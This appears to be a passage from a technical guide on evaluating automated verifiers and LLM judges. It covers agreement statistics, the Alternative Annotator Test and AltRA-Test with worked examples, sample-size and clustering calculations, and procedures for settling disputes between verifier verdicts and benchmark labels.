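Zhang and colleagues applied all four tests to the official verifiers of 146 airline and banking tasks from τ²-bench, a benchmark for customer-service agents. The verifiers for 89 tasks passed every test. For 33 tasks, the verifier rejected doing nothing but accepted at least one near miss. These verifiers rejected, on average, only 53% of a task's near misses. For the other 24 tasks, the correct solution did not change the database, so the database comparison could not distinguish it from doing nothing. On 23 of these, an agent that did nothing got full marks. No verifier rejected a harmless variant.

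The τ²-bench verifiers are too lenient, but machine-written verifiers are often too strict. On 33 tasks from Terminal-Bench, which tests agents at a computer's command line, the verifiers written by Veritas accepted only 45% of the reference solutions. A test set made only of failures would not have revealed this.

Zhang and colleagues also tested the attempts themselves. On τ²-bench and SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of changes to real software projects, they deleted one check at a time from a verifier and confirmed that at least one attempt then got the wrong verdict. If none had, the attempts would not have been testing that check. On SWE-bench Verified, they also ran every attempt three times and excluded two tasks whose verdicts changed.

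People also have to examine the cases where a verifier accepts an attempt that was meant to fail. On Terminal-Bench, Zhang and colleagues made 133 attempts by cutting short the reference solution or damaging its output, and 44 passed the official tests. Of these, 15 had the same effect as the reference solution, for instance because the cut had removed only a line that printed a message. Zhang and colleagues inspected the other 29 by hand and found that 19 still met every requirement of the task, while 10 were real failures that the tests had missed. Without these checks, they would have counted 34 correct verdicts as errors by the official tests.

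The same method works when the verifier is a language model. MCP-Atlas, a benchmark for agents that use software tools, uses one model to judge all its tasks. Zhang and colleagues gave this judge the reference answers for 500 tasks, and it accepted every required fact on 475. It rejected a correct paraphrase on 47 tasks and changed its verdict on 72 when given the same input twice. Its instructions allow numbers to be off by up to 5%, but it rejected numbers that were 4% off on 100 tasks and accepted numbers that were 6% off on 40.

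A verifier that passes all these tests can still fail on kinds of attempts its builder didn't anticipate. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that real agents' attempts may be harder to judge than constructed ones. A reference standard for agent tasks therefore also needs a sample of real runs, labelled by people who can inspect the files or databases the agent changed.

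## Measuring the verifier against expert verdicts

Once a reference standard exists, the builder runs the verifier on the same items, without letting it see the expert verdicts, and compares the two sets. Since raw agreement can hide either kind of error, a useful report includes:

- sensitivity and specificity, with the number of correct and incorrect items behind each (anyone who later wants to correct a score for the verifier's errors will need these)
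- kappa, with the share of incorrect items in the test set, since kappa depends on it
- the experts' agreement with one another, from verdicts they gave independently
- the share of items on which the verifier gave no usable verdict
- the same figures for each type of item that matters in use

### Agreement with experts and among experts

How good a verifier's kappa is depends on how well the experts agree with one another. A kappa of 0.75 is disappointing if experts reach 0.90 with each other, but about as good as anyone could expect if they reach 0.75. The Universal Verifier's kappa of 0.39 with blind annotators, for example, compares with 0.57 among the annotators themselves.

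*Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025) compared 54 models with three trained annotators. The annotators scored 1,994 answers to questions from six datasets, giving each answer 0, 0.5 or 1 according to how well it matched a reference answer, and the models did the same task. The annotators' average kappa with one another was 0.801.

Many studies report only the correlation between a model's scores and people's. Han and colleagues illustrate the weakness of this measure with a hypothetical judge that scores every answer about 0.3 too low. Its scores rise and fall with the humans', so the correlation is 0.95, but its kappa is only 0.45. A verifier with that fault would reject far too much good work. The 36 real models with a correlation of at least 0.80 had kappas from 0.709 to 0.813.

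The paper also classes 23 models as "human-like" and four as "super-consistent", meaning that these four agree with people more than people agree with each other. These labels deserve little weight. The four models have kappas of 0.804 to 0.813, at most 0.012 above the human figure, but the sampling error on a kappa near 0.8 is roughly ±0.02 with about 2,000 items. One model was classed as human-like with a kappa of 0.753, partly because the human average used for this test depends on which model is in the group.

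Newer models did not always agree more closely with human annotators. The chat version of GPT-5 had a kappa of 0.720, compared with 0.811 for the much older Llama 3 70B. Kappa measures only agreement, so the lower score could mean that GPT-5 made more mistakes or that it caught some the annotators missed. The models were also given the reference answer, so these results don't apply to verifiers that must find the evidence themselves.

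In *SciIntBench*, Meguimtsop, Pacheco and Acuna (2026) asked 16 models for help with research misconduct, such as inventing missing data, and also made legitimate requests. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 judged whether each of the 21,600 responses complied or refused, and three people independently judged 1,000 of them. The paper compared several kinds of agreement among these judgments.

| Raters compared | Kappa |
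|---|---|
| One human with another | 0.852 to 0.894 |
| One model judge with one human | 0.804 to 0.922 |
| GPT-5.5 with the human consensus | 0.857 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 with the human consensus | 0.868 |
| GPT-5.5 with Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.942 |

The fairest comparison is between the first two rows, since both match one rater with another. By that measure, the judges did about as well as an additional human would have. A judge's agreement with a consensus of three people should be higher, because a consensus contains fewer random errors than one person's verdicts.

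The two models agreed with each other more closely than either did with people. The last figure comes from a larger set of 20,548 responses, so it isn't strictly comparable. Still, the closer agreement may mean that the models share the same mistakes, which is a reason not to use a second model in place of human verdicts.

GPT-5.5 completed 99.5% of its judgments and Claude Opus 4.7 completed 95.5%. Evaluations should report these completion rates, because a verifier that fails to answer the hardest items will look more accurate when it is scored only on the rest.

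### Results for each type of item

An overall agreement score can hide the errors that matter most. Meguimtsop and colleagues' main finding is that models refused 79.4% of the most overt requests for misconduct but only 28.3% of the most covert. A judge that overlooked subtle refusals would produce part of this gap, and a kappa of 0.857 over all responses would not rule that out. Readers need the judge's error rates for overt and covert requests separately to trust the comparison.

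Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, show how much a combined score can leave out. They had 45 scientists spend 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. The criticisms came from the papers' official reviewers and from three AI reviewers. A scientist in the same subfield judged whether each criticism was correct. If it was, the scientist rated its significance and, unless it was insignificant, judged whether its evidence was sufficient.

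On all three criteria combined, the reviewer built on GPT-5.2 scored 60.0%, compared with 48.2% for the highest-rated human reviewer of each paper. The AI reviewers made more incorrect criticisms than that human, but they scored well because their correct criticisms were more often significant and well supported. An editor who mainly wants to avoid false alarms would therefore rank the reviewers differently from one who wants to find important problems.

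The study picked the top human reviewer after the ratings were in, which favours the humans because the best of several scores is usually partly luck. But the AI reviewers could list at most five criticisms, which favours them because a short list is easier to keep good. They averaged 4.2 criticisms, while human reviews averaged 8.8. If those averages held for the reviewers compared, GPT-5.2 would have made about 2.5 fully sound criticisms per paper and the best human about 4.2. The AI format also required quoted evidence, which probably raised the AI reviewers' scores on the third criterion.

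The scientists' ratings measure how many criticisms were sound, but not how many flaws each reviewer missed, because nobody has a complete list of a paper's flaws. Kim and colleagues instead measured how much the reviews overlapped. A single AI reviewer raised 27.1% of the points in a human review, and a second human reviewer raised 25.8%. To learn how many errors a verifier misses, a builder needs test items with planted errors.

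According to the scientists' comments, most of the AI reviewers' incorrect criticisms came from not knowing a subfield's conventions, losing track of material across a long paper and its supplements, or exaggerating minor issues. Someone testing a verifier of research reports could therefore score claims that depend on a supplementary file separately from claims that can be checked against the main text alone.

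### Samples balanced on the verifier's own verdicts

When a verifier rejects few items, having experts check equal numbers of accepted and rejected ones distorts the measured error rates unless the builder reweights the results. Oversampling flagged claims, as DeepFact-Bench does, has the same effect.

Take the verifier from the first worked example, which accepts 865 of 1,000 claims and rejects 135. Its true sensitivity is 95% and its true specificity is 90%. Suppose experts check 100 claims from each group and find the following:

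| | Accepted by the verifier | Rejected by the verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Correct claims | 99 | 33 |
| Wrong claims | 1 | 67 |
| Claims each one stands for | 8.65 | 1.35 |

Sensitivity calculated directly from the sample is 99 ÷ (99 + 33), or 75%, and specificity is 67 ÷ (67 + 1), or 98.5%. Both figures are misleading, because the verifier does not reject a quarter of good claims or catch almost every bad one.

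They can be corrected by weighting each claim by the number of claims it represents. The 99 accepted claims that were correct represent 856, and the 33 rejected claims that were correct represent 45, so sensitivity is 856 ÷ 901, or 95%. The one accepted claim that was wrong represents 8.65, and the 67 rejected claims that were wrong represent 90, so specificity is 90 ÷ 99, or 91%.

Reweighting removes the distortion, but the specificity estimate is still uncertain because it depends heavily on how many of the 100 accepted claims were wrong. It would be 100% if none had been wrong and 78% if three had been. If false acceptance is the main concern, experts should therefore check more accepted claims than rejected ones. The precision of flags needs no correction because it concerns only the rejected claims, and 67 of those 100 were wrong.

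### The Alternative Annotator Test

None of these figures is enough to determine whether a verifier can replace a person. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a statistical test for deciding this. The test compares the model with each human in turn to see which better matches the remaining humans.

1. At least three people label the same random sample of items, and so does the model. The paper recommends 50 to 100 items.
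2. Leave out one person. For each item, work out the share of the remaining people who gave the same label as the model, and the share who gave the same label as the person left out.
3. The model gets a point if its share is at least as high as the person's, and the person gets a point if theirs is at least as high as the model's. A tie gives both a point.
4. Choose a margin, written ε, by which the model may fall short because it costs less. The paper suggests 0.2 if the humans are experts, 0.15 if they are trained annotators and 0.1 if they are crowd workers.
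5. Test whether the person's lead is smaller than the margin, using the formula below.
6. Repeat for every person, and correct for having run several tests.
7. Accept the model as a replacement if it wins against at least half of the people.

For step 5, let *d* be the person's points minus the model's on one item, so that *d* is 1, 0 or −1. The test statistic is:

t = (mean of *d* − ε) ÷ (standard deviation of *d* ÷ √number of items)

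A strongly negative *t* is evidence that the model falls short by less than the margin. For fewer than 30 items, the paper recommends a test that does not assume a normal distribution.

The correction in step 6 is the Benjamini–Yekutieli procedure, which limits the expected share of false wins among the wins. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares each with a threshold that depends on its position *i* among the *m* people:

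threshold = (i ÷ m) × 0.05 ÷ (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m)

With three people, the thresholds are 0.009, 0.018 and 0.027. The model wins every comparison up to and including the last one whose p-value falls within the corresponding threshold.

### An example with three experts

Suppose three experts, Ana, Ben and Chloe, and a verifier each accept or reject the same 100 claims. All four agree on 61 claims. On another 15, the experts all agree but the verifier disagrees with them. On the remaining 24, one expert disagrees with the other two. That expert is Ana on 12 claims, Ben on 9 and Chloe on 3. The verifier agrees with the other two experts on 10 of Ana's 12 claims, 7 of Ben's 9 and 1 of Chloe's 3.

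First leave out Ana. When Ben and Chloe disagree with each other, any verdict matches exactly one of them, so Ana and the verifier tie. The verifier does worse than Ana only on the 15 claims where it contradicts everyone. It does better on the 10 where Ana stands alone and the verifier joins the other two. Everything else is a tie. The mean of *d* is therefore (15 − 10) ÷ 100, or 0.05, and its standard deviation is 0.5. With a margin of 0.2:

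t = (0.05 − 0.20) ÷ (0.5 ÷ √100) = −3.0

| Expert left out | Verifier worse | Verifier better | Mean of *d* | t | p-value | Threshold | Verifier wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 15 | 10 | 0.05 | −3.00 | 0.002 | 0.009 | yes |
| Ben | 15 | 7 | 0.08 | −2.58 | 0.006 | 0.018 | yes |
| Chloe | 15 | 1 | 0.14 | −1.59 | 0.057 | 0.027 | no |

The verifier wins against two of the three experts, so it passes. Yet it disagreed with the majority on 21 claims, while Ana, the least reliable expert, disagreed on only 12. The verifier passes because of the margin. With a margin of 0.1, *t* for Ana would be −1.0, and the verifier would lose to all three.

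Calderon and colleagues found the same sensitivity in their data. Nearly every model they examined passed on nearly every dataset with margins above 0.3, and nearly every model failed with margins below 0.05. The researchers accept any margin that can be justified, and they list the consequences of mistakes among the things to consider. When a verifier guards against serious errors, the expense of experts alone is a weak justification for a margin of 0.2. Anyone reporting a pass should give the result at several margins.

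To compare several verifiers, the paper recommends the average share of items on which the model gets a point. In the example this is 85%, with most of the points coming from ties, even though the verifier is further from the majority than any of the experts.

### Rare errors and the choice of humans

Ties cause a more serious problem when the correct verdict is the same for most items. Suppose 10 of 100 claims are false, and all three experts judge every claim correctly. A verifier that accepts every claim is wrong on 10 and ties with the experts on the other 90. The mean of *d* is 0.10 and *t* is −3.3, so the verifier beats all three experts at the 0.2 margin even though it catches no false claims.

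Calderon and colleagues recognise the weakness and offer a correction that weights each item by the total number of items divided by the number with the same majority label. The person left out doesn't count towards the majority. Here each false claim gets a weight of 10 and each correct one 1.11. The weighted mean of *d* rises to 0.5, far beyond the margin, so the verifier fails.

The correction also reduces how much the sample can establish:

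effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² ÷ sum of the squared weights

For these 100 claims, that is 200² ÷ 1,111, or 36. Anyone testing a verifier used mainly to find rare errors should use the weighted version and plan for a larger sample than the usual 50 to 100.

The paper applied the unweighted test to six models on ten datasets. At least one model passed on nine of the datasets with some form of prompt. The results varied with the question. In ratings of skin-lesion images, every model tested passed on colour features but struggled with asymmetry and irregular borders, so a builder should run the test separately for each type of item. The correction for multiple tests must then cover all the p-values together, which means 15 for five types of item and three experts.

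A model can also pass because the humans judged poorly. Calderon and colleagues ask researchers to publish how often the humans agreed with one another, and to use a smaller margin and more items when agreement is low. If only one trusted expert is available, they propose recruiting several non-experts and testing whether the model matches the expert better than the non-experts do. A pass then means the model is preferable to hiring more non-experts, which is a much weaker result than showing that it can replace the expert.

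### AltRA-Test

The older test needs the same people to label many of the same items, which is often impractical in large projects because a specialist may have time for only a few long reports. *ALTRA-TEST* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, November 2026) removes this requirement. Every item still needs at least three human labels, but they can come from different people for each item, and the test never uses the labelers' names.

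The test compares an all-human panel with a panel in which the model has taken one person's place. It measures agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance as kappa does but can handle more than two raters. The procedure is:

1. Draw items at random from the sample, with replacement, until there are as many as in the original sample.
2. For each drawn item, pick three of its human labels. These form the all-human panel.
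3. Replace one of the three, chosen at random, with the model's label. These form the mixed panel.
4. Calculate the agreement of each panel over all the drawn items, and subtract the all-human figure from the mixed one.
5. Add the margin to this difference.
6. Repeat several hundred times. The model passes if the fifth percentile of the results is above zero.

The margin depends on how much the humans disagree:

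margin = 0.1 × (3 ÷ panel size) × (1 − agreement of the all-human panel)

With panels of three, the mixed panel may have at most 10% more disagreement than the all-human one. If the experts' agreement is 0.80, the margin is 0.02, so the mixed panel's agreement must be reliably above 0.78. If their agreement is 0.40, the margin is 0.06. The margin is therefore smallest where experts agree most, whereas the older test suggests its largest margin for experts.

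The verifier in the example with Ana, Ben and Chloe would fail. Two of these experts picked at random disagree on 16% of claims. Replacing one of the three with the verifier raises this to 22%, an increase of more than a third. Correcting for chance makes little difference to the comparison if both panels accept similar shares of claims.

Omar and colleagues tested the method on simulated labels, where they knew whether the model was more or less accurate than the humans. With four possible labels and 200 items, it accepted 98% of the better models and about 1% of the worse ones. With 100 items, it accepted 88% of the better models. With only two labels, it accepted 82% of them even with 200 items. Most verifiers use just two labels, accept and reject, so their builders should plan for more than the 100 items that Omar and colleagues say often suffice.

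The test covered 18 models and 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. With the default prompt, models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset, or 35%. Using the best prompt for each combination raised this to 47%, but that figure somewhat overstates performance, since choosing among several prompts on the test data gives a model extra chances to pass by luck. The dataset mattered more than the model. Every model passed on one set of restaurant reviews, and none passed on a dataset about loneliness where people agreed at 0.90.

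One image dataset also had independent correct answers. Of the 9 combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as the average human, 8 passed the test. None of the 36 less accurate combinations passed. This is the best evidence that the test works outside simulations, but the task was naming the object in a small picture, which has clear answers.

On the datasets where both tests could run, they gave the same decision in 68 of 94 cases. In the other 26, the model passed one test and failed the other. For this comparison, the paper used a margin of 0.1 for the older test, regardless of who the annotators were. A builder should choose the test and the margin before seeing the results.

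AltRA-Test also becomes unreliable when people barely agree, because the margin grows with their disagreement. In the simulations, a model that gave random labels never passed when human agreement was above 0.1, but passed 62% to 92% of the time when agreement was below 0.05. Omar and colleagues recommend using the test only when human agreement is at least 0.2.

### Errors that the model shares with the humans

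Both tests use human labels as the truth, so neither can detect an error that the model and the humans share. Calderon and colleagues prove that under their test the ideal model for accept-or-reject labels returns the humans' majority verdict on every item. Such a model would repeat every mistake the majority makes and still get a perfect score.

The tests can favour the worse of two verifiers. Suppose all three experts overlook the same ten false claims out of 100. A verifier that also accepts them loses nothing, while one that rejects them scores ten losses against each expert, which may make it fail at a margin of 0.1.

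Omar and colleagues simulated a milder version of the problem, in which people who made a mistake tended to choose the same wrong label. The test accepted 91% of the better models when they did not share this tendency and all of them when they did. It accepted 2% of the worse models in both cases. But the simulated humans were right at least half the time on every kind of item, so the simulation doesn't cover errors that nearly everyone misses.

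Experts miss many errors, as the DeepFact specialists and the annotators of medical chatbot answers did. In such fields, a test based on labels from unaided experts mainly measures whether the model misses the same errors they do.

The same test is better run with an adjudicated reference standard in place of the remaining humans. Calderon and colleagues describe this variant for cases where correct answers are available. The model and each expert get a point for matching the reference, and the margin is zero, so the test checks whether the model is more accurate than each expert working alone. The experts' verdicts must be the ones they gave before adjudication. Known-answer items are especially useful because their correct verdicts don't depend on what any of the experts noticed.

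### How many items are enough

A small sample leaves more uncertainty than most people expect. Suppose a verifier is right on 46 of 50 items, or 92%. The Wilson interval, a standard method that works well for rates near 0% or 100%, is:

(p + z²/2n ± z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here *p* is the observed rate, *n* is the number of items and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. If the verifier is right on 46 of 50 items (92%), the interval runs from about 81% to 97%, so the verifier could be wrong on as many as one item in five or as few as one in thirty. If it is right on 184 of 200, also 92%, the interval narrows to about 87% to 95%.

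If the true error rate is *r*, the chance of seeing no errors in *n* independent items is (1 − r)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when *r* is about 3/*n*, so if 50 items show no errors, the true error rate could still be about 6%.

When estimating an error rate, *n* is the number of items on which the verifier could have made that error. For false acceptance, *n* counts only the incorrect outputs, which are often a small part of the sample. The table shows what can be concluded when a verifier rejects all of a given number of incorrect outputs, and how many randomly chosen outputs the experts would have to check to find that many incorrect ones.

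| Incorrect outputs, all rejected | False acceptance rate still possible | Outputs to check if 10% are incorrect | Outputs to check if 2% are incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 100 | 500 |
| 30 | 10% | 300 | 1,500 |
| 60 | 5% | 600 | 3,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 3,000 | 15,000 |

A random sample of 100 outputs can therefore give a fair estimate of sensitivity but almost no assurance about false acceptance. Planting errors or sampling suspicious items more heavily provides that assurance with far less expert time than random sampling. However, planted errors may be easier or harder to catch than natural ones, and a sample weighted towards suspicious items needs the correction described above.

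These calculations assume that the items are independent, which claims from the same document usually are not. If a verifier misunderstands a report's method, it may misjudge a dozen claims at once. Statisticians estimate the loss of information with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (items per document − 1) × correlation between items in the same document

Dividing the number of items by the design effect gives the number of independent items that would be equally informative. DeepFact-Bench has 621 test claims from 15 reports, or about 41 per report. If the correlation within reports were 0.1, a value chosen only for illustration, the design effect would be about 5, and the 621 claims would be as informative as about 123 independent ones.

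The usual remedy is to resample whole documents. Each repetition draws 15 reports at random from the 15, with replacement, keeps all the claims in each one drawn, and calculates the verifier's sensitivity and specificity. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the results for each measure is its interval. With so few reports, even this interval tends to be too narrow.

Both replacement tests treat items as independent, so they pass models too easily when many items share a source. AltRA-Test can easily be adapted to draw documents instead of items in its first step. For SciIntBench, the scenario is the natural unit to draw, because each of the 270 scenarios produced 80 responses (five versions of the request across 16 models).

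Clustering also affects how to divide a fixed number of checks, say 600, among reports. With the same correlation of 0.1, checking 40 claims in each of 15 reports gives about as much information as checking 122 independent claims, while checking ten in each of 60 reports gives about as much as checking 316. The second design therefore measures a verifier much more precisely, but the experts need time to read the extra reports.

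## When the verifier and the existing label disagree

A verifier that checks labelled data will contradict some of the labels. When they disagree, the verifier is wrong, the label is wrong, or occasionally both are, and whoever maintains the data has to find out which. The error rates of the verifier and the labels give a first estimate of how likely each is to be wrong.

### How likely the label is to be wrong

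Suppose every item has two possible verdicts, accept or reject, and the label and the verifier make mistakes independently. Call the label's error rate *e* and the verifier's *v*. They disagree only when exactly one of them is wrong. The label alone is wrong with probability e(1 − v), and the verifier alone with probability v(1 − e). The chance that a disputed label is wrong is therefore:

e(1 − v) ÷ (e(1 − v) + v(1 − e))

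If 5% of 1,000 labels are wrong and a verifier errs 10% of the time, it contradicts 45 of the 50 wrong labels and 95 of the 950 correct ones, so only 45 of the 140 disputes, or 32%, involve a wrong label. If 39% of the labels are wrong and the verifier errs 13% of the time, it contradicts 339 wrong labels and 79 correct ones, so 81% of the disputes involve a wrong label.

| Labels that are wrong | Verifier errs 5% | Verifier errs 10% | Verifier errs 13% | Verifier errs 25% |
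|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 28% | 16% | 12% | 6% |
| 5% | 50% | 32% | 26% | 14% |
| 10% | 68% | 50% | 43% | 25% |
| 20% | 83% | 69% | 63% | 43% |
| 39% | 92% | 85% | 81% | 66% |

A disputed label is more likely to be wrong than right only if the verifier is more accurate than the labels. The 81% figure combines the DeepFact specialists' error rate on known-answer items with the error rate of DeepFact-Eval running on GPT-5. It is probably too high for ordinary research claims, on which the specialists may have been wrong about 13% to 45% of the time. That range would put the chance that a disputed label is wrong between 50% and 85%.

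Changing every disputed label to match the verifier leaves the labels with the verifier's error rate. In the 5% example, that doubles the number of wrong labels from 50 to 100. In the 39% example, it cuts them from 390 to 130, but 79 of the 130 would have been correct before the change. Comparing the labels with the same verifier again would not reveal these new errors, because they would match its verdicts. Disagreement alone therefore rarely justifies changing a label, though it is a good reason to recheck the item.

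The chance that the label is wrong also depends on whether the verifier or the human labellers rejected the claim. Suppose 100 of 1,000 claims are wrong, and the labellers missed 40 of them but never rejected a correct claim. A verifier that accepts 95% of correct claims and catches 90% of wrong ones would reject 36 of the 40 missed errors and 45 of the 900 correct claims. When it rejects a claim that the labellers accepted, the label is therefore wrong 44% of the time. The verifier would also accept 6 of the 60 wrong claims that the labellers rejected, and the label is right in all 6 cases.

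Confident verdicts deserve more weight because *v* is lower for them. *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024) found that when a model was more than 95% confident, over two thirds of the labels it disagreed with were human errors.

### Several models against one label

Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, measured how often disputed labels are wrong in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes. People have relabelled its 50,000 validation images twice, so the wrong labels are largely known. According to the main relabelling, 11.1% of the original labels are wrong. That share rises to 28% among images where one standard classifier, ResNet-50, contradicts the label, and to 61% among those where all 66 classifiers in a group contradict it.

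These results also allow a rough test of the formula. ResNet-50 disagrees with the label on a quarter of the images, which implies that it disagrees with about 20% of the correct labels. With *e* at 11.1% and *v* at 20%, the formula predicts that 33% of disputed labels are wrong, a little above the 28% that Guo measured. The prediction is too high because ResNet-50 gives the same wrong answer as the label on more than a third of the mislabelled images, whereas the formula assumes a fifth. ResNet-50 was trained on ImageNet's training labels, so it may have picked up some of their mistakes.

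Requiring unanimity makes each flag more reliable but finds fewer errors. All 66 classifiers contradict the label on only 3.8% of images, and these images account for about a fifth of the wrong labels. Even among these, nearly four in ten of the flagged labels are correct.

Agreement among models is weaker evidence than it looks because their mistakes overlap. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026) compared three models that answer multiple-choice questions about images. When two of them got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 64% to 74% of the time, compared with 26% to 27% when the researchers paired answers to unrelated questions. The paper therefore uses unanimous disagreement with the existing label only to decide which questions people should review first.

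*Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget* (2026) takes the same position on questions where seven model runs agree on an answer that differs from the label. The researchers checked three disputed science questions by hand. In one, independent evidence suggested the label was wrong. Another was ambiguous, and the third listed the same wrong option more than once.

### Audit-then-score

Huang and colleagues devised a procedure called audit-then-score for settling disputes. It starts from a seed benchmark in which every claim has its source report, a label and a rationale for the label. Each round then has five steps:

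1. The verifier judges every claim, and the system stores all its verdicts.
2. Where a verdict differs from the incumbent label, the verifier files a challenge, consisting of its proposed verdict and a rationale with evidence.
3. An adjudicator compares the new rationale with the incumbent one and accepts the challenge only if the new evidence or reasoning is stronger.
4. Each accepted challenge replaces both the label and its rationale, and the maintainers publish the result as a new version of the benchmark, with a log of the changes.
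5. The system scores the verifier's stored verdicts against the new version.

The rule in step 3 keeps the existing label in a tie. This makes sense when most challenges are wrong, as they are in the 5% example. Keeping the rationale gives later challengers something specific to refute, and later adjudicators don't have to reconstruct why the label changed.

A score means little without the version number of the labels, because the labels change. Huang and colleagues recommend comparing verifiers either on one frozen version or by re-scoring their stored outputs on a version named in the report. They would stop the rounds when the budget runs out, when accuracy on known-answer items levels off, or at a date set in advance.

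The specialists who had labelled DeepFact-Bench took part in a test of the procedure. After labelling alone in Round 0, they ruled on challenges from three successively stronger AI agents. The hidden known-answer items, mostly real sentences with an inserted error, stayed in the set throughout.

| Round | Challenger | Claims needing expert work | Share of expert time | Accuracy on known-answer items |
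|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 621 | 65.5% | 60.8% |
| 1 | SmolAgents, GPT-4.1 | 361 | 21.1% | 80.4% |
| 2 | DeepFact-Eval, GPT-4.1 | 247 | 7.7% | 85.3% or 86% |
| 3 | DeepFact-Eval, GPT-5 | 182 | 5.7% | 90.9% |

The paper gives two figures for Round 2, which differ by one item. The rise from Round 2 to Round 3 is about 5 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.4 to 7.9 from resampling whole reports.

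The experts also spent less time per claim in later rounds, a little over half as long in Round 1 as in Round 0 and about 30% as long in Rounds 2 and 3. This was probably in part because they already knew the reports.

Huang and colleagues also tried a stricter rule that changed a label only if both the expert and an AI adjudicator accepted the challenge. Accuracy rose from 86% to 88% in Round 2 but fell from 90.9% to 90.2% in Round 3. On 143 items, the differences are about three items and one item, so the test can't show which rule is better. In principle, a second adjudicator blocks some bad changes and some good ones, and is more useful when most challenges are wrong.

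### What the experts did with the challenges

Huang and colleagues also break down the known-answer items by who was right before and after one round of adjudication. They do not say which round, but the totals match Round 1. The item counts below are calculated from their percentages.

| Expert alone | Agent | Expert after adjudicating | Items | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | right | 64 | 44.8% |
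| right | wrong | right | 19 | 13.3% |
| right | wrong | wrong | 4 | 2.8% |
| wrong | right | right | 32 | 22.4% |
| wrong | right | wrong | 8 | 5.6% |
| wrong | wrong | wrong | 16 | 11.2% |

The experts alone were right on 61% of the items, the agent on 73%, and the experts after adjudicating on 80%. The experts did more than copy the agent, since always deferring to it would have left them at 73%. They adopted its verdict on 32 of the 40 items where only the agent was right, and kept their own on 19 of the 23 where only they were right.

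The adjudicators corrected none of the 16 items that both the verifier and the existing label had gotten wrong. These made up more than half of the 28 errors that remained after the round. An adjudicator who ruled correctly on every dispute would still have reached only 89% accuracy.

The formula fits these data well. The experts were wrong on 39% of items and the agent on 27%, so it predicts that 63% of disputed labels were wrong. In fact, 40 of the 63 disputed labels were wrong, which is also 63%.

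The experts accepted 80% of the correct challenges and 17% of the incorrect ones. If those rates held in the example with 5% label errors and a 10% verifier error rate, the experts would accept 36 of the 45 correct challenges and about 17 of the 95 incorrect ones. The number of wrong labels would fall from 50 to about 31, whereas accepting every challenge would double it. Adjudication can therefore improve a good set of labels even when two in three challenges are wrong. However, the 17% is uncertain because it is based on 4 of 23 items, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 37%.

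The study had no control group of experts who re-examined the claims without an agent's arguments, so it's unclear how much of the improvement came from the arguments and how much from a second look. Accuracy rose as the agents got stronger, but the experts worked with the agents in order of strength, so they also had more experience each time they reached a stronger one. The 16 uncorrected items don't resolve this, because the procedure sends back only disputed claims and the experts may not have looked at those items again.

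Two other features of the experiment could have affected the rulings. The experts were judging challenges to their own labels, which may have made them reluctant to change them. But their pay depended on passing a hidden test, which may have made them more willing. They also knew which rationale came from the agent. Huang and colleagues told them that both sides made mistakes and did not tell them how good each agent was.

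Only the final score of 90.9% is clearly too high to be explained by growing distrust of the reports, since rejecting every known-answer item would score 84%. The experiment is good evidence that specialists can tell strong challenges from weak ones, but it doesn't show that the labels of ordinary claims are now 91% accurate.

### How often challenges succeed

In 2024, Wei and colleagues compared the verdicts of SAFE, their snippet-based checker, with crowd workers' labels on about 16,000 facts. The two agreed on 72%. The team re-examined 100 of the disagreements and sided with SAFE in 76. Yet SAFE later scored only 55.9% on DeepFact-Bench, so success against crowd labels on simple facts is a poor predictor of how a checker will do against specialists on research claims.

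More recent studies give very different success rates. The first three rows of the table come from Huang and colleagues, who examined DeepFact-Eval's disagreements with older fact-checking datasets. The fourth comes from *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (Berriche, Shalby and colleagues, 2026), which audited tests of cybersecurity knowledge. The last two come from *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026), which looked for unsupported content in news summaries. They cover the cases where GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash both contradicted the label.

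| Labels challenged | Disputes examined | For the verifier | For the label | Neither, or unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciFact | 29 | 4 | 6 | 19 |
| ExpertQA | 30 | 28 | 2 | 0 |
| Factcheck-Bench | 36 | up to 32 | 4 | unclear |
| Eight cybersecurity benchmarks | 998 | 238 (23.8%) | 653 (65.4%) | 107 |
| QAGS-C | 21 | 15 | 6 | 0 |
| SummEval | 63 | 55 | 8 | 0 |

The variation comes partly from what each study counts as a success. SciFact pairs scientific claims with abstracts, and in 12 of the 29 disputes the abstract did not support the label. One claim labelled true was that the gene CHEK2 is not associated with breast cancer. The abstract reported no convincing link for the gene's common variants, but also described a rare mutation that seemed to roughly double the risk. The expert changed the label to false.

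An unsupported label can still be correct, though. In another dispute, an abstract reported no increase in serious heart problems among adults taking ADHD medication, while DeepFact-Eval cited newer studies with longer follow-up that found more cardiovascular disease. The label matched its abstract, but the verifier was checking the claim against the wider literature.

In Factcheck-Bench, some of the 32 disputes attributed to faulty labels have no correct answer. For example, whether China's Olympic success since the 1980s has been "remarkable" is a matter of opinion, so the right response is to remove the item from scoring. Other labels were plainly wrong, such as one that marked as false the claim that computing with an abacus doesn't need much energy.

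The ExpertQA result is the most favourable to the verifier. The experts reached it without seeing the label or DeepFact-Eval's verdict. It covers a random 30 of 76 disputes, after Huang and colleagues had set aside 14 sentences that made no checkable claim. If the same share of all 76 labels were wrong, more than a third of the 200 sampled labels would be wrong, even though the original annotators had marked every one "definitely" correct or incorrect. That is possible, but the experts could use language models in their research, which might have led them to make the same mistakes as DeepFact-Eval.

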